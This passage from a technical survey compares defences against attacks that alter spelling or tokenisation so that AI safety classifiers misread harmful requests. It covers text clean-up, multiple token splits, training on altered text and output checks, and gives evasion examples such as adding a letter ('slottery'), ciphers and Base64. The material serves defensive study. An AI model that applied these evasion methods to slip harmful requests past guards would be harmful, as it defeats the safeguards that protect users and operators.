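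| Average | 0.405 / 0.473 | 8.7% / 3.0% |

The clean-up recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 without retraining. However, Górski and colleagues wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them, and they caution that the test is little evidence of how well the clean-up would work against an attacker who adapts to it. It performed worst when several alterations were combined, which such an attacker would probably try.

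None of these steps repairs "slottery", because it consists of ordinary letters. A spelling corrector can repair it by finding the nearest dictionary word, but it will also change correct text. It may change the surname "Lotter" to "Lottery", the Swedish word "slott" (castle) to "slot", or a variable called "lst" in program code to "last". A corrector that checks words one at a time also misses an added letter that produces a real word, as when "rain" becomes "train".

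*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, correcting spelling and removing punctuation sometimes damaged valid commands, while tidying spaces left ordinary typing errors in place. The strongest clean-up method replaced each command with the nearest one on an approved list, but it sometimes picked the wrong command, and it restricts users to the list. A chat assistant can't use such a list because it has to accept any request.

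An operator can limit the damage from clean-up by cleaning only the guard's copy and sending the original to the guarded model. Sending the cleaned text to both models would give them the same characters, but users would get worse answers. Reducing runs of spaces, for example, destroys the indentation that groups lines in Python code. With separate copies, a clean-up error can only change the guard's verdict. The guard can also score both versions and use the higher score, in case the clean-up has removed something that mattered.

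Clean-up should happen only at inference. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning the training text as well removed the altered examples the detector would have learned from, so its final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

### Scoring several segmentations

A guard can also score several token sequences for the same text and use the highest score:

risk = max(score of split 1, …, score of split k).

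Scoring a message under several token splits and keeping the highest score addresses misses caused by an unlucky split. If the guard scores "slot" + "tery" at 0.2 and "s" + "lottery" at 0.9, the message gets 0.9 and the guard blocks it. The Unigram translation tested by Schulz and colleagues is a simpler, related method that replaces the guard's usual split with one alternative.

The difficulty is finding the right split. A program can vary a BPE tokeniser's output by skipping merges at random. In the earlier example with nine merges, "slottery" becomes "s" + "lottery" if the program skips the merge of s and l but applies the six that build "lottery". If it skips each merge independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of this is

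0.1 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5%.

Ten attempts would include the right split about 42% of the time, and 20 attempts about 66%. The guard must run on each different split, although it can process them as a batch if the hardware has the capacity.

Taking the highest score also increases false positives, as it does when a guard scans several windows of one text. The increase could be large, because a guard trained only on canonical splits may score unusual ones erratically.

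Published tests of this exact rule on guards are hard to find, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) examines a related method that compares two classifiers' scores and treats disagreement as a warning. Some pairs had very different tokenisers, so that 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens. Disagreement revealed attacks aimed at only one classifier. The paper also considers attackers with four levels of knowledge about the second classifier. The attack stalled at the fourth level, but the paper warns that this result depends on one search procedure and doesn't rule out a better attack.

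Another defence is to vary the splits during training instead of at the time of use. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary training, it answered 94% correctly, but only 6.1% when a search chose the splits that misled it most. After training on randomly sampled splits, it answered 69.6% correctly under the same kind of search. The test was fairly demanding because the search used the trained model's own scores.

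The training adds no delay when the model is in use, and accuracy on text tokenised in the usual way stayed about the same. Steger and colleagues tested question answering, so the benefit for safety classifiers is still a guess. They also changed the tokenisation without changing the letters, whereas an attacker who can send only text has to change the letters to change the tokenisation.

### Training guards on altered text

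Training on altered text can help a guard that understands broken words poorly. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a Russian and English guard with 0.6 billion parameters. They altered both harmful and harmless training examples in eight ways, including inserting symbols, capitalising letters at random and mimicking text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. If only the harmful examples had odd spelling, the guard could learn to block text just for being oddly spelled.

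The guard was tested on 345 harmful Russian requests and 450 harmless ones on related topics, before and after the text was altered. After alteration, the miss rate rose from 4.1% to 12.3% and the false-positive rate from 5.3% to 13.9%. On a wider set of 4,234 unaltered harmless requests, the false-positive rate was 1.6%. The guard flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between alphabets.

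The next table compares it with other guards on the same test. The figures come from a separate run and differ slightly from those above.

| Guard | Misses, unaltered | Misses, altered | False positives, altered | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6 billion parameters | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% | 97 ms |
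| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 38% | 16% | 24% | 86 ms |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses fewer altered requests than a Qwen3Guard model of the same size, with about the same share of false positives. The larger Qwen3Guard models flag far fewer harmless requests but take seven to eleven times as long as HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Llama Guard 4 catches more harmful requests after the alterations, but it also flags nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. A low miss rate on altered text can therefore mean that a guard flags almost anything unusual. The comparison favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the test and used it to guide development.

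The guard sometimes failed on alterations that differed slightly from those in its training. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, although its training had included such text. The training program had converted six Russian letters differently from the test program. After the developers matched the two programs and rebalanced the training examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Because they made both changes, the drop doesn't show how much the letter mismatch alone mattered. Still, attackers are unlikely to use alterations that exactly match the training program's.

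Oblakov and colleagues tried six rounds of extra data and one change to the training objective. The number of altered attacks the guard caught and the number of altered harmless texts it flagged tended to rise and fall together. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they retrained chat models to refuse altered requests. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro tests used only fixed alterations and did not include an attacker who adapted to the guard.

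### Classifiers that work on characters or bytes

A classifier that works directly on characters or bytes has no vocabulary of words to disrupt. One simple type counts short runs of letters. "Lottery" contains twelve runs of three to five letters, such as "lot", "otte" and "ttery". The table shows how many remain after different changes to the word.

| Text | Original runs that survive |
|---|---|
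| slottery | 12 of 12 |
| l0ttery (with a zero) | 6 of 12 |
| lot-tery | 4 of 12 |

Adding a letter to the start of a word leaves all the evidence in place, and the other changes leave some of it. The new runs of letters, such as "slo", could still make a harmful verdict less likely if they often occur in harmless text.

Górski and colleagues built such a classifier, which also uses whole words and pairs of words and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. On text like its training data, it had an average F1 of 0.868, against 0.911 for their fine-tuned language model. On the 520 harder prompts, it scored 0.462 and the language model scored 0.496. So this kind of classifier can come close to a small neural guard on unaltered text. They didn't test it on the altered versions, and a method based on counting will miss harmful requests that use unfamiliar words.

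Neural models that read bytes can take more context into account, but they have longer inputs to process. At four characters per token, a 512-token English text becomes about 2,048 bytes. In a standard design, the part of the model that compares every position with every other then needs

4² = 16 times

as much computation. If the model has only 512 positions, it covers a quarter of the text. Most Cyrillic letters take two bytes and most Chinese characters three, so the input grows differently from one language to another.

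Byte-level models aren't necessarily robust. In the TokSuite comparison, the byte-level model lost about as much accuracy as a model using GPT-2's tokeniser on English text with errors and on decorative characters. A byte-level model still has to learn that "slottery" means "lottery", and replacing a letter with a look-alike changes the bytes.

### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use a tokeniser to detect disguised text instead of repairing it. Their filter calculates

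characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

and flags a text if the result is below a threshold. BPE gives common strings their own tokens, so ordinary English averages four or five characters per token. Encoded text contains few familiar strings and breaks into shorter pieces. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.79 characters per token. After a cipher moves each letter three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 each.

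They collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each one in five ways: with that cipher, as Base64 (a standard code for sending data as text), as binary digits, backwards, and with digits in place of many letters. The table gives the thresholds they chose and the results for all encodings combined. The last column is inferred from their published accuracies.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (inferred) |
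|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | about 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | about 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | about 1.2% |

Zychlinski and Kainan don't report false positives separately, but the rate can be estimated from their accuracy figures. With Qwen's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% in each of four tests, which combined the same ordinary prompts with a different type of encoded prompt each time. The identical results suggest that the errors came from the ordinary prompts. These made up half of each test, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them. At that rate, a million ordinary messages would produce about 8,000 false alerts. Traffic with more code or web addresses could produce more.

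The filter can't detect small changes. Suppose a text has 100 characters in 22 tokens, and one added letter splits a word into two tokens:

- before: 100 ÷ 22 = 4.55
- after: 101 ÷ 23 = 4.39

The ratio falls by 0.16 and stays far above every threshold in the table. Getting below GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92 would require splitting 19 of the 22 tokens this way, which gives 119 ÷ 41 = 2.90. By contrast, encoding the whole text cuts the ratio by more than half in the cipher example. The filter therefore complements a guard that can't interpret codes, but it doesn't stop TokenBreak.

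Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the filter to a sliding window of, for example, five tokens to find an encoded passage inside ordinary text. Averages over such short windows are unreliable. If each word is one token and includes the space before it, "If I am to go" has 13 characters in five tokens, or 2.6 per token, which is below all four thresholds. But "won the slottery last", with "slottery" split into two tokens, has 21 characters in five tokens and passes at 4.2 per token.

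Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the basic filter misclassifies it as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokeniser to recognise such scripts. It often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one symbol on its own. A three-character greeting becomes six tokens, so the decoded text is at least twice as long as the original. English text stays the same length when decoded this way. The system can then exempt Chinese and Arabic from the threshold, but it would no longer detect encoded text in those scripts.

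### Checking the output

A check on the guarded model's reply can catch a request that the input guard misread. If someone asks about the "slottery", the model will probably answer about the "lottery" in ordinary spelling, so the output guard receives the intact word. This works whatever caused the input guard's mistake, including a difference in clean-up or input length. It doesn't help if the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply too, as in the test where GPT-3.5 wrote with emojis. An agent's actions need a check before they run, because the harm may be done by the time a reply appears.

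Oblakov and colleagues tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro on two sets of replies in Russian, without showing it the requests that had produced them.

| Set of replies | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 4.3% of 884 | 18.0% of 61 |
| Set reserved for a final test | 56.3% of 71 | 22.4% of 85 |

The reserved set consisted of replies to attacks, many of them written in character as part of a role play. The guard flagged 22 of 40 harmless refusals and 18 of 31 harmless answers. Flagging a refusal does little harm, since the user would have been refused anyway, but flagging a harmless answer withholds a reply the user should have received. Including the original request might have helped the guard distinguish a role play from a harmful answer, and Anthropic's newer classifiers evaluate the request and reply together.

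Two checks can be much stronger than one. If the guard missed 12.3% of altered requests and, independently, 18.0% of harmful replies, both checks would fail on only

0.123 × 0.180 ≈ 2.2%

of altered requests that the guarded model was willing to answer. On ordinary traffic, false positives of 1.6% and 4.3% would combine to about 5.8%. The independence is plausible when the reply has normal spelling, but less so for topics that the guard judges badly in any spelling.

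An output check also delays the reply if the application waits for the full text before showing any of it. A streaming guard, which checks the text as it is generated, avoids most of this delay, but the user may read part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it.

### Comparing costs and evidence

The table leaves out classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activity, because the published tests of Anthropic's system didn't vary the spelling. "Delay" means the time added to a system that already has an input guard.

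| Defence | Cause addressed | Evidence | Delay | Effect on harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and spacing clean-up | Look-alikes, invisible characters, spaced-out words | Changed verdicts fell from 8.7% to 3.0%; no informed attacker | Negligible | Small if only the guard's copy changes |
| Spelling repair | Broken words in ordinary letters | Damaged valid commands in tests on robots | Small | Can misread names, code and other languages |
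| Highest score over several splits | Unlucky token boundaries | No direct test found for guards | One guard run per split | More false positives |
| Training on random splits | Unfamiliar token sequences | 69.6% accuracy instead of 6.1% under a search; puzzles only | None | No loss on the puzzles; unknown for guards |
| Training on altered text | Poor understanding of broken words | 12.3% of altered attacks missed; no informed attacker | None | 13.9% of altered harmless requests flagged |
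| Character or byte classifier | Dependence on a token vocabulary | Close to a small neural guard on unaltered text | Low for counting, high for long byte inputs | Not measured on altered text |
| Characters-per-token filter | Wholesale encoding | At least 99.7% accuracy on five encodings; no informed attacker | Negligible | About 0.4% to 1.2% of English prompts flagged |
| Output check | Misses at the input, whatever the cause | 18% to 22% of harmful replies missed | Up to the full length of the reply | 4.3% to 56.3% of harmless replies flagged |

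Cleaning the guard model's copy of the input is the easiest defence to justify because it adds almost no computation and reverses many alterations. An output check covers more causes of failure, but an operator would need to measure its false positives before deploying it. The evidence for scoring several tokenisations of the same input is too limited to recommend it over training the guard on varied tokenisations.

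### Tests on an operator's own system

An operator can start by checking whether ordinary typing errors change the classifier's verdicts. It takes messages with known labels, adds a few typos to a copy of each, and scores both versions at the usual threshold. It should count harmful messages that now pass separately from harmless ones that are now blocked, because missed harmful messages are a security problem, while wrongly blocked messages are a problem for users.

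David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran a test of this kind on probes, making about three small changes per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or dropping a full stop. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, one probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Training on similar errors raised it to 93.8%. The paper cites a finding that over 40% of real user inputs contain typing or grammar errors, so a guard that fails this test will make mistakes even if nobody attacks it.

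The operator should set the threshold on its own harmless traffic. When Górski and colleagues set thresholds using a collection that contained almost no safe text, the classifier flagged every safe message as crime.

Next, the operator can run its clean-up program on real code, customers' names and every language it serves, and count how many of the classifier's verdicts change. A guard trained on altered text also needs to be tested on kinds of alteration that weren't in its training. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 30.7% of harmful requests after an informal rewrite that its training hadn't included, compared with an average miss rate of 12.3%.

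The hardest test is to give skilled testers a description of all the defences and let them revise their texts after each failure. The testers should then send any text that gets past the defences to the guarded model, to measure how often attacks succeed end to end.

The operator needs a large sample to show that false positives are very rare, because the 3/n limit for rare evasions also applies here. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless messages with none flagged.
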